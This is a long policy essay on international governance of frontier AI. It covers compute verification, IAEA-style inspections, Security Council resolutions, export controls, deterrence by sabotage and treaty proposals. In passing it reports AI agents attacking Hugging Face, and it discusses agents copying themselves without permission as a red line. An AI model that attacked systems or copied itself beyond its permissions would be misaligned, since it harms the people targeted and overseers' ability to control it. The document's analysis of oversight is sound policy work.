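| Register of chips | Feasible soon for new chips, incomplete for old ones | Chipmakers, their governments and owners |
| Location by timed signal | Close to wide use, with weak points in chip security | Chip designers and data-centre operators |
| Satellite search | Usable now above about 10 MW | Nobody in the country under observation |
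| Electricity records | Usable now, less informative for small sites | Utilities and the host government |
| Physical inspections and cameras | Usable now | Host government and operator |
| Sensors on chips' power supply | Promising experiments | Host government and operator |
| Limits on network speed | Feasible soon | Operator and equipment makers |
| Network monitors | Still in development | Operator, and experts from both sides to vet the devices |
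| Chip logs and proof of training | Unsolved research problems | Chip designers and developers |
| Proof of which model answered | Working prototype, too costly for every answer | Developer |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now, with uncertain results | Employees, and governments willing to protect them |
| National intelligence | In use now, with uncertain results | Nobody in the country under observation |

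*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reaches a similar view after sorting 20 mechanisms by readiness. Most of those available today support monitoring or administration, while the ones a treaty would need most, such as compute meters on chips and proof of training, still require research. Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. If that effort began in early 2027, verification would be ready in 2032, after the earliest forecast dates for AGI but well before the later ones. Governments that could not wait for the technology could let inspectors live on site, and switch off any chips whose use could not be confirmed.

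### Protecting secrets

To prove that it had kept an agreement, a developer might have to show rivals its most valuable data and weights. Shavit and Harack et al. both propose a neutral data centre that each side has checked and that has no outside connection. The developer would first submit only hashes, which commit it to a particular set of records without revealing them. Later it would bring the records to the centre, where agreed software would check whether they matched the hashes and complied with the rules. Only the result would leave the centre.

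The United States and China would both have to trust the hardware used to verify an agreement. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which the company denied. Chinese officials would probably be just as suspicious of a monitoring feature built into American chips. Separate devices might be easier to accept if experts from both countries had taken them apart and examined them. Technicians could attach some of these devices to existing chips.

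Military computing is even harder to verify, because neither government would want foreigners near a cluster used to break codes or plan operations. Harack and colleagues assume a future treaty might have to cover even these uses, and believe confidential checks could eventually verify them. The parties could instead exempt a limited number of military chips. But 7,900 chips could complete the banned run within a year, so the exemption would have to be smaller than that and shrink as algorithms improved.

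The monitoring could also give an authority too much power. With small changes, a chip that reports its activity to an authority could let that authority switch it off. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown. They would also monitor only uses of thousands of chips over months, which would exempt universities and small companies.

### What nuclear inspectors do

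The IAEA's safeguards are the closest working example of such a system. States declare their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check the declarations against their own measurements, with seals and cameras as further safeguards. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), notes that the IAEA increasingly supplements its visits with round-the-clock surveillance.

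The IAEA uses two definitions to decide how closely to monitor nuclear material. A "significant quantity" is roughly enough material to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. "Timely detection" means noticing the loss of that amount before anyone could turn it into a weapon. The IAEA aims to detect a loss within about one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for material in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

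An AI agreement could adopt both ideas. In the example, the significant quantity would be 2.9 million chip-days, and timely detection would mean noticing a run well before its hundredth day. But while physics largely fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. At a threefold reduction each year, this is like the plutonium needed for a bomb falling from 8 kilograms in 2026 to 0.9 kilograms in 2028.

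Iraq exposed a gap in the original safeguards. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA's regular inspections covered only the material that Iraq chose to declare, and inspectors found the accounts in order. After the war, they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, with some of the work done at a site they had been visiting.

The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which more than 140 states have since brought into force. These states declare much more of their nuclear activity, including research and the manufacture of centrifuges. Inspectors can visit other places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may reveal traces of undeclared work. The equivalent for AI would let inspectors enter a suspicious warehouse as well as the registered data centres.

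In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, but inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the IAEA asked to visit two more sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision, but expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The inspectors had found the discrepancy early, but they had no power to make North Korea comply.

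### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them without leaving a trace. Plutonium cannot be copied, so inspectors who find that some is missing may still recover it, but if they discover a banned model a month after its training ended, copies may already have spread. Shavit acknowledges that his system cannot deal with copies. It could catch a training run before it finished if inspectors looked for a fraction of the banned amount of computation, but they would have to examine more chips. Scher and Thiergart would also secure data centres so tightly that weights could not leave them. That would help with monitored models, but not with weights that a developer had already published.

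Mixed use is a less decisive objection. Shavit replies that nuclear inspectors faced it too, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. However, enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can detect with a swab years later, while a finished computation leaves only records, which the owner can delete. AI inspectors therefore depend much more on devices that keep an independent record while the chips are running.

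The most serious difference is that developers can improve AI without a large training run, by training an existing model further, giving it better tools or letting it work longer on each problem. An agreement could limit these activities as well. MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training, a thousandth of the run in the example. On the same assumptions, 29 chips could reach that limit in 100 days, and no satellite could find them.

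Shavit replies that the training runs that most worry society are probably those near the frontier, which will continue to need many chips. This is persuasive if the goal is to slow a race between leading developers, but less so if the goal is to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, because that ability costs less to develop every year even if the frontier does not advance.

Harack and colleagues considered verification workable even though they assumed that algorithms would improve quickly and that developers could train models across scattered sites. Koopmanschap and Barten give a possible reason, which is that if inspectors monitor every chip individually, a falling limit makes their work more expensive but still possible. Only unregistered chips would escape monitoring. Governments could therefore begin registering new chips before they agree on any limit. Each year they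 wait adds to the number of unregistered chips that inspectors would later have to find.

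## How binding decisions are made and enforced

Inspectors who find a breach still need a body with the power to act on it. The UN Security Council is the only international body that could order every state to halt a dangerous AI system. It has used Chapter VII of the UN Charter to impose general laws on all states, but it has so far only held meetings on AI.

### Two resolutions that bound every state

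The Council has mostly used Chapter VII against particular countries, such as Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But in resolutions 1373 and 1540, it required all governments to adopt certain laws.

| | Resolution 1373 | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|
| Date and vote | 28 September 2001, unanimous | 28 April 2004, unanimous |
| Background | The attacks of 11 September, 17 days earlier | Fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction, and the exposure of a Pakistani scientist's nuclear smuggling network |
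| What every state must do | Make it a crime to finance terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge | Outlaw efforts by non-state actors to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and control related materials and exports |
| Follow-up | States report to a committee of Council members | States report to a committee of Council members |

Several of the duties in resolution 1373 came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified. The Council made them binding on all member states less than three weeks after the September 11 attacks. The treaty did not take effect until April 2002. The Council adopted resolution 1540, on weapons proliferation, about seven months after President George W. Bush called for such a measure in a speech to the General Assembly.

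An AI resolution on the same model could work like this:

1. The Council determines that the misuse of frontier AI, or loss of control over it, threatens international peace.
2. It requires every state to make developers on its territory get an independent test before they release a model above a capability threshold or use it widely inside the company.
3. It requires every state to have the legal power to shut a model down, and to warn other states of serious incidents.
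4. It creates a committee with technical staff, and states report to it on the laws they have passed.

Little of the preparatory work has been done. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* finds that the Security Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks and has barely worked out when AI would amount to a threat to the peace. It recommends regular briefings and a clearer account of how the Council would make that judgement. It concludes that a dedicated AI committee would need more agreement among the permanent members than exists.

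Security Council Resolution 1540 may already cover some dangerous AI models. It requires states to have laws against helping terrorists make biological weapons, and to control "related materials", which include technology on their own export control lists. If a government listed a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the resolution would arguably require it to secure that model, without a new Council vote. But the resolution targets non-state actors, which it defines as people and organisations acting without a state's lawful authority. This probably excludes companies developing AI legally, so the resolution would do little about loss of control over AI.

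### The objections to the Council as a legislature

Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, voted for resolution 1540 in 2004 but first argued that fifteen states had no right to legislate for the other UN members, which now number 178. India, which had no seat, raised similar concerns. The Charter's drafters gave the Council emergency powers to deal with particular threats, and states normally take on permanent duties only by consenting to a treaty.

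The resolution's supporters replied that Article 39 sets no limit on the kinds of threat the Council can address. Existing treaties dealt mainly with weapons held by states, and a new treaty on terrorists would have taken years. Dozens of other governments also spoke to the Council in an open debate before the vote. More than 180 states have since reported to the committee, which suggests that most accepted the result even if they disliked the method.

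If the Security Council wrote an AI resolution in the weeks after a disaster, haste could leave the wording vague. Resolution 1373 did not define terrorism, and some governments cited it to justify sweeping laws against their opponents. A vague duty to control "dangerous AI" could similarly give governments an excuse to censor speech or read citizens' conversations with chatbots. A precise capability threshold and an expiry date would help.

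An expiry date also has a drawback, because a single permanent member can end the resolution by vetoing its renewal. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the mandate for the experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea. The sanctions remained in force, but the Council lost its independent monitors. When a resolution has no end date, however, any permanent member can veto its repeal. An American president might therefore refuse an open-ended AI resolution, knowing that a later president could not cancel it if any of the other four permanent members objected.

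### What the veto means for frontier AI

All five permanent members backed resolutions 1373 and 1540 because they wanted other governments to take measures that the five were already taking or willing to take. A limit on frontier AI would burden the United States and China far more than any other country, and either could veto it.

The two governments are more likely to agree on a rule that mainly restricts others, such as a duty to keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. Even this rule could be difficult to agree on, because it might require limits on models with public weights, and China promotes open-source AI. The rule would also help the two leading powers stay ahead, which is the kind of unfairness critics of Council legislation had in mind.

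The Council has limited the use of a veto in advance once, when it endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in 2015. Under its resolution, the old sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Because a veto could only block that vote, no permanent member could use one to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure, known as snapback, in August 2025. The sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

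The United States and China could in principle accept similar terms for AI, under which restrictions on chip sales would return automatically if inspectors reported a breach. They would have to agree to this before either was under suspicion. A government that rejects the outcome can still ignore it, as the Iran case shows.

### The Council's meetings on AI

Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) traces the Council's formal interest in AI to Britain's presidency in July 2023. The main meetings since then have had different subjects.

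| Date | President | Main subject | Outside experts and executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | AI's opportunities and risks for peace and security | Jack Clark of Anthropic and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | AI in conflicts | Yann LeCun of Meta and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Responsible use of AI under international law | Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi of Stanford |
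| 23 September 2026 | France | Safety risks of increasingly capable AI | Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and Bengio |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | Conflict resolution and new technology | Mirjana Spoljaric of the Red Cross, Jenna Russo of the International Peace Institute and Frederick Humphries of Microsoft |

At the 2023 meeting, Clark told the Council that big technology companies could not be trusted to guarantee the safety of their own systems, and he asked governments to develop ways to test those systems (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*).

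In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach became public, the heads of the AI companies gave the UN Security Council much the same message. Amodei thought the equivalent of a "country of geniuses" in data centres might be only a year or two away, perhaps less. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he asked states to agree that nobody may use AI to build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for the risks of misuse and loss of control.

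Altman worried that people would lose control of the future to AI, or that one person, company or country would use the best models to impose its will on everyone else. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, he asked for standards on capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting, and wanted accountable governments to shape them through democratic processes. Altman and Amodei both said their companies could slow down on their own. Altman said OpenAI had already done so over safety concerns. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow as much as necessary, but added that managing these risks was too big a task for any one company.

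Bengio told the Council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but have no convincing technical solutions. The companies say that competition forces them to continue, but he replied that the race results from their own choices and that they could slow down. He called for governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

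Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, suffered the breach, instead considered unequal access to AI a greater danger than powerful AI itself, because it leaves defenders weaker than attackers. According to Reuters, Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. A resolution that denied most users access to strong models could therefore leave victims less able to defend themselves.

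The Council could adopt Amodei's first request most easily, because biological weapons are already illegal and resolution 1540 covers terrorists who seek them. Common tests do not need Chapter VII. The Council could not issue a licence itself, but it could require states to introduce one. However, RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* ("No agreement on AI at the UN summit") reports that the meeting ended without an international agreement or a shared limit on the pace of development.

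Two months later, the Council returned to the broader subject of technology in armed conflict. Representatives of 85 states and six organisations took part, according to Huế ngày nay's *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* ("Vietnam calls for promoting the role of technology"). Guterres warned of AI on the battlefield, AI-driven falsehoods and an uncontrolled race between companies and countries. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Council it has a special duty to stop competition over technology from destabilising international peace. He again asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, supported by credible, independent oversight. Yeni Şafak adds that he called for direct communication channels between countries to prevent miscalculation.

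### The American position

The US government has consistently rejected international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised control at the Council in September 2025 (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). In India the following February, he said "we totally reject global governance of AI" (The Telegraph India, *We reject global AI governance*).

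President Trump made the same point to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, and Kratsios repeated it to the Security Council the next day. Kratsios said that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator" and that each country should legislate for its own people, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. But he supported international dialogue and thought bodies like the Council should share best practice that helps countries build their own expertise.

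Kratsios also argued that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand. That is a good reason to study frontier AI before writing detailed rules for it, but the United States had voted against appointing the Panel, which exists to improve that understanding. Kratsios was also willing to have national regulators, to whom the same argument applies.

Washington objects specifically to foreign control, since it has already used its own authority over American developers. In June 2026, two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days, which *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) attributes to the US government. Readiness requires someone to be able to order a halt within days, so a government that can do this already meets much of the standard. But other governments had no say when their users lost access, and they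 would have none if Washington declined to stop a model that endangered their people.

### The Chinese position

China is more favourable to the UN. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as "not opposed to international oversight of the technology within UN framework". In May 2026 China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, supported a central role for the UN in AI cooperation, according to Xinhua's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends*. In November he called the UN the main channel for governing technology, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad.

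China might still refuse to let the UN slow its developers. At the September meeting, Fu asked for development and security to be given equal weight. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes him criticizing "certain major Powers" that use a technological monopoly to dominate others. He also called for more open-source cooperation and said technology giants should submit to the law and public oversight.

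In a position paper to a UN meeting on cybersecurity in July 2026, China argued that every country has the right to choose its own path in developing AI and that none should form exclusive technology blocs. Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* reports that China also proposed a global system for testing how much cybersecurity risk large AI models pose. A right to choose one's own path is hard to reconcile with a Council order to stop a training run. China therefore seems to support the UN in setting shared standards, aiding poorer countries and opposing American export controls, but not in limiting China's own progress.

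The two governments differ more in what they say than in what they would accept. Neither has offered to let an international body decide what its developers may build. The proposed global test is probably their best chance of agreement, because the US government already has its own testing agreements with developers. The US could take part without recognising any UN authority over the results.

### What other members want

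Most of the other states that have spoken want more international control than either leading power. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment with the dawn of the atomic age, and his British counterpart, Ed Miliband, promised to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, argued that the Council is responsible for any technology affecting warfare, sovereignty and geopolitical stability, and should not wait for a collapse to act. He also warned against both too much and too little regulation, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

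Other governments care as much about the distribution of AI as about its safety. In the 2025 debate, Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister said that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had the necessary regulations, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*. Russia instead warned at the 2024 meeting against rules written by the West, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. Russia also has a veto, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not guarantee a resolution.

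A contributor to IPS Journal complains that the September meeting ignored AI's effects on jobs, inequality and young people's mental health, which are already harming people. Three of the four speakers ran AI companies, and none was a woman or came from civil society or the Global South. The contributor suggests the Council could have invited Maria Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair.

The complaint about the speakers is fair, and the problem is easy to fix. The complaint about the subject is less convincing, because the Council's authority comes from its responsibility for peace and security. If it treated unemployment as a threat to the peace, the five governments with vetoes would gain a say in every country's labour policy, and many of the states that want more attention to jobs would object. The Global Dialogue already covers development and inequality. The danger is that ministers and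 the press will pay attention only to the Council, and few of them will read the Dialogue's summaries.

### Trade restrictions on outsiders

If the Council cannot act, states can put economic pressure on countries that stay outside an agreement. Under the Montreal Protocol, members had to ban imports of ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members within a year of its entry into force, and later banned exports to them. They also agreed to stop importing some products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed outside therefore risked losing its suppliers and customers. Every UN member state eventually joined, though cheap substitutes and funding for poorer countries also helped.

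The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered a ban on goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with such solvents. They decided it was not feasible. An AI agreement would likewise have to exempt ordinary goods made with the help of AI and restrict trade in models, cloud services and chips.

The Montreal Protocol also allowed members to keep trading with a non-member that could show it was following the rules. A similar provision would be useful in an AI treaty, because a government that stayed out of the treaty for political reasons could still meet the safety standards and keep trading with members.

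Any group of states with a large market could use such restrictions. They would work best against smaller countries that might otherwise attract developers with lax rules. Their main weakness, as with certification, is that they would hardly work if both the United States and China stayed out. The best remedy is for an AI agreement to set a threshold for entry into force, as the Montreal Protocol did, that cannot be met until at least one of the two has joined.

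In July 2026, Altman proposed a version that begins with the United States, an American-led forum that would set standards and provide AI to the countries and companies that follow them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Governments would gain access to AI by joining and lose it if they broke the rules. Losing access would matter less if they could get Chinese models instead, as Hugging Face did. Excluding China would give Beijing a reason to offer those models on more favorable terms, so the standards would be easier to enforce if China could join too.

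### Control of chip exports

A few governments have more leverage through chips than through trade in finished AI products. The United States controls the designs of most leading AI chips, and its export rules extend to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea control other essential steps in production. Together, the five could cut off almost any country from leading AI chips, but the other four would find it hard to act against the United States because most of them rely on it for their defence.

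The effect of export controls would be gradual, so they are better at slowing a rival than at stopping a particular training run. Suppose a country has 10% of the world's AI computing power and can buy no more chips, while the world total doubles every year. Its share falls to 5% after one year and 2.5% after two. It would drop far behind the leaders, but it would still have its original chips. If it had 100,000 of them, it could complete the training run of 10²⁶ FLOP from the previous section in about 29 days.

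Critics object that export controls encourage the target country to build its own chip industry, which would make the controls ineffective. China has invested heavily in domestic chips since the American restrictions of 2022, and it cites those restrictions as evidence that Washington wants to hold it back. Supporters reply that advanced chip factories take many years to build, and that slowing a rival gives governments time to negotiate. This is a reasonable answer if governments use that time. In June 2026 Amodei called for democracies to form a coalition to secure AI supply chains, coordinate on risks and share the benefits, according to ANI's *AI risks are here, time for tough rules*. Such a coalition could strengthen the democracies' position in talks with China, but it could also convince China that the talks were meant to keep it behind.

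Exporting governments currently restrict chips to protect a national lead, whatever the buyer does. To enforce an agreement, they would have to promise to sell to states that accept inspections and to stop if inspectors report a breach. China would then have something to gain by complying. But the promise would have to be credible, and American policy changes quickly. The Biden administration issued rules in January 2025 that sorted countries into tiers for chip exports, and the Trump administration withdrew them four months later.

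### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes a harsher form of enforcement. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their reasoning is as follows:

1. One state sees that a rival is close to AI that would let it dominate everyone else.
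2. If the rival succeeds, the first state will be at its mercy. If the rival loses control of the AI, both will suffer.
3. The first state therefore has a strong reason to sabotage the project in either case, with spies and cyberattacks at first and perhaps with strikes on data centres as a last resort.
4. The rival expects this, so it holds back or agrees to limits.

"Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, argues that the leading powers already face the threat that rivals will sabotage their AI projects, because this is relatively easy to do. It recommends that governments make clear which actions would provoke which responses, and build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. The United States and China are the most likely to use the threat, chiefly against each other, though other states with strong cyber forces could also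 try.

The main objection is that a state may not know when to act. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is hard to miss. A state trying to stop a rival's AI project would have to strike before the project succeeded, and it might be unable to tell a decisive project from an ordinary one. Even METR found much of its evidence from inside Anthropic ambiguous, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less. The state might attack too early, or wait until the model's weights had been copied elsewhere.

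Supporters of deterrence reply that large AI projects are hard to hide because they employ many people and use enormous amounts of power. They also argue that deterrence can work even when neither side is certain which actions would provoke a response. Their case is plausible for today's largest computing clusters, but will become less so as better algorithms allow projects to use smaller ones.

Sabotage may also push a programme into hiding. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, and the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then put more effort into its secret nuclear work, including the enrichment programme that inspectors missed until 1991. An attack on a data centre could have a similar effect, and it could start a war if the attacker and the target were both nuclear powers.

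Sabotage is the only one of the three ways to enforce limits without the Council that could seriously threaten the United States as well as China. That makes it dangerous to rely on, but it also gives both governments a reason to prefer inspections. If each could check that the other was not seeking dominance, neither would have to decide whether to attack based on a guess.

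## What a treaty or an international AI agency would do

If the United States and China want to inspect each other's AI projects rather than sabotage them, they need to agree on what inspectors may see and what happens if they find a breach. Governments, companies and campaigners have proposed five main kinds of arrangement. These range from the weakest, which would leave every decision to national governments, to the strongest, which would ban training any more models on the scale of today's leading ones anywhere in the world.

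### Guterres's risk-management framework

On 23 November 2026, António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados co-hosted. allAfrica lists six elements: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do these things alone. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

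The framework would not be binding. Before the summit, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," according to Global Issues. He described it as something countries could use to build their own safety infrastructure. Guterres told the summit that he did not assume one model would suit everyone. He wanted governments to use common terms, make their assessments comparable and share the lessons of serious incidents, according to WAM (2026).

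A voluntary text can still have legal effect if lawmakers refer to it. In 2023 the US government's standards institute published a voluntary guide with almost the same name, the AI Risk Management Framework, and Colorado's 2024 AI law gave companies a legal defence if they followed it. A small country could refer to a UN framework in its own law in the same way and save years of drafting.

Guterres also wants "independent and credible oversight" behind the framework, as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). This is harder to reconcile with Gill's description, because an overseer must be able to examine what a company or government is doing and object to it. Few governments will grant that power under a text that is neither a treaty nor a regulation. Neither man has proposed a capability threshold at which any duty would begin.

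Guterres asked states to develop the framework within a year, but in his closing remarks he asked them only to "begin discussions". The obvious meetings for agreeing on a text are the Global Dialogue in May 2027 and the review of the Global Digital Compact that September. Consensus may be hard to reach, since an Assembly committee split 79 to 57 over a different AI text two days after the summit.

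The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed that countries in a region share pools of AI chips. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* ("Greatest transfer of power in human history") calls the Call to Action a political appeal without firm funding, and found no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. The organisers had never planned a negotiated outcome.

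Support for Macron's Paris Declaration seems to have grown by then. Gill counted 17 states and ten developers supporting it on 20 November, and Macron told the summit that 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders had signed. The Canadian list had only six countries, but neither outlet's report names the new supporters.

### The Nordic call

Norway and Finland had asked for something stronger two months earlier. Their statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

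1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and see that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

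The first demand leaves a gap, because a company cannot make testing mandatory for itself and the signatories do not promise to pass the laws that would. The third is cautiously worded but ambitious, because the UN has no body that does any of those three things for frontier AI. It also includes a trigger, but crossing the threshold would lead only to a meeting. Governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds, as Hindustan Times points out. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews.

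The first 22 signatories were leaders representing 20 states and the European Commission, with both the president and the prime minister signing for Finland. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes Singapore as the only Asian country involved, but Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates also signed, as did Kenya, South Africa, Canada and Australia. None of the Security Council's five permanent members was among the first signatories, so the group began without the United States and China, the two governments that could do most to carry out its demands. By 20 November, 32 states had signed.

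The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down, and Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against extreme AI risks, thought they should go further. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wanted every country to require licences before a company develops or releases a system, to make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. He also wanted a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Each government could act on these proposals without a treaty. But only a government with a frontier developer on its territory can license or halt development, so the realistic option for most signatories is to exclude companies from their markets.

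### A framework convention and red lines

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims, creates a regular conference of its parties and leaves specific duties to later protocols. Each protocol binds only the states that ratify it. The experts whom the Council of Presidents convened in 2025 asked for such a convention on AGI. A first protocol might cover incident warnings, and a later one might set limits on training.

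The second step can be quick or very slow. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two and a half years after the ozone convention. They adopted the climate convention in 1992, but their first binding emission targets, in the Kyoto Protocol, took effect only in 2005 and without the United States. Climate negotiators had to deal with most of the world economy. The number of companies involved in frontier AI is closer to the number that made ozone-depleting chemicals, but unlike those chemical makers, AI companies have no substitute product to sell.

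Supporters of red lines would start with the prohibitions. Maria Ressa, who became co-chair of the Panel months later, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN in September 2025. CeSIA, a French think tank, organised it with two partners, and more than 200 public figures signed. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it. Their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. The organisers thought a treaty would also need verification and an independent body to oversee it. The deadline is now weeks away, and governments have not begun to negotiate a list. Guterres named red lines among his four priorities in Geneva in July, according to IISD, but he did not include them in the six elements he listed in Bridgetown.

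A ban on a use of AI is much easier to obey than a ban on an AI behaviour. A government can decide today to keep AI out of its nuclear launch procedures. A developer that promises its agents will never copy themselves is making a prediction about software it does not fully understand, and has to support it with tests. If an agent never copies itself in 1,000 independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident only that it would do so less than about 0.3% of the time. Over a million uses, that would still allow up to about 3,000 violations. A treaty that prohibited behaviours would therefore need a standard for how much testing is enough.

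### An agency on the IAEA model

"Governance of superintelligence", a short statement published by OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever in May 2023, is the best-known version of this idea. They expected the world to eventually need something like an IAEA for projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They wanted individual countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say. They also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year.

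Guterres expressed support for such an agency within weeks. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) mentions his support and drafts a moratorium that borrows principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. By 2026 governments, rather than the company, were promoting the idea. The Nordic leaders favour it, but in July Altman proposed an American-led forum, which would be far less likely to inspect OpenAI on behalf of other countries.

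The IAEA has less power than many of its admirers suppose. National regulators, not the agency, license reactors and decide which ones may operate. If IAEA inspectors find a serious discrepancy, the agency's 35-member board of governors decides whether the state has broken its obligations and reports any breach to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The board can cut off the agency's assistance to that state, but wider sanctions are up to the Council or individual states.

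An AI agency modeled on the IAEA could report publicly that a country had hidden a training run, but it could not order the run to stop. If the country were the United States or China, the case would end in the Security Council, where that country would veto any action. The agency OpenAI proposed in 2023 would have been considerably stronger than the IAEA because it could have restricted deployment.

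### A treaty to halt the path to superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed of the strong proposals. Its four authors at MIRI believe that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They set two limits on the computing power for a training run:

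- below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer needs approval and monitoring;
- above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model at all.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the upper limit. People could keep using it, but nobody could train its equal. The limits are cautious because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They are also meant to prevent anyone from training such a model in the first place, since a treaty would otherwise have to police its use as well.

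Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. On the assumptions used for verification above, 16 such chips would take almost five years to reach the upper limit but 18 days to reach the lower one, so a small laboratory might carry out an unapproved run without inspectors noticing.

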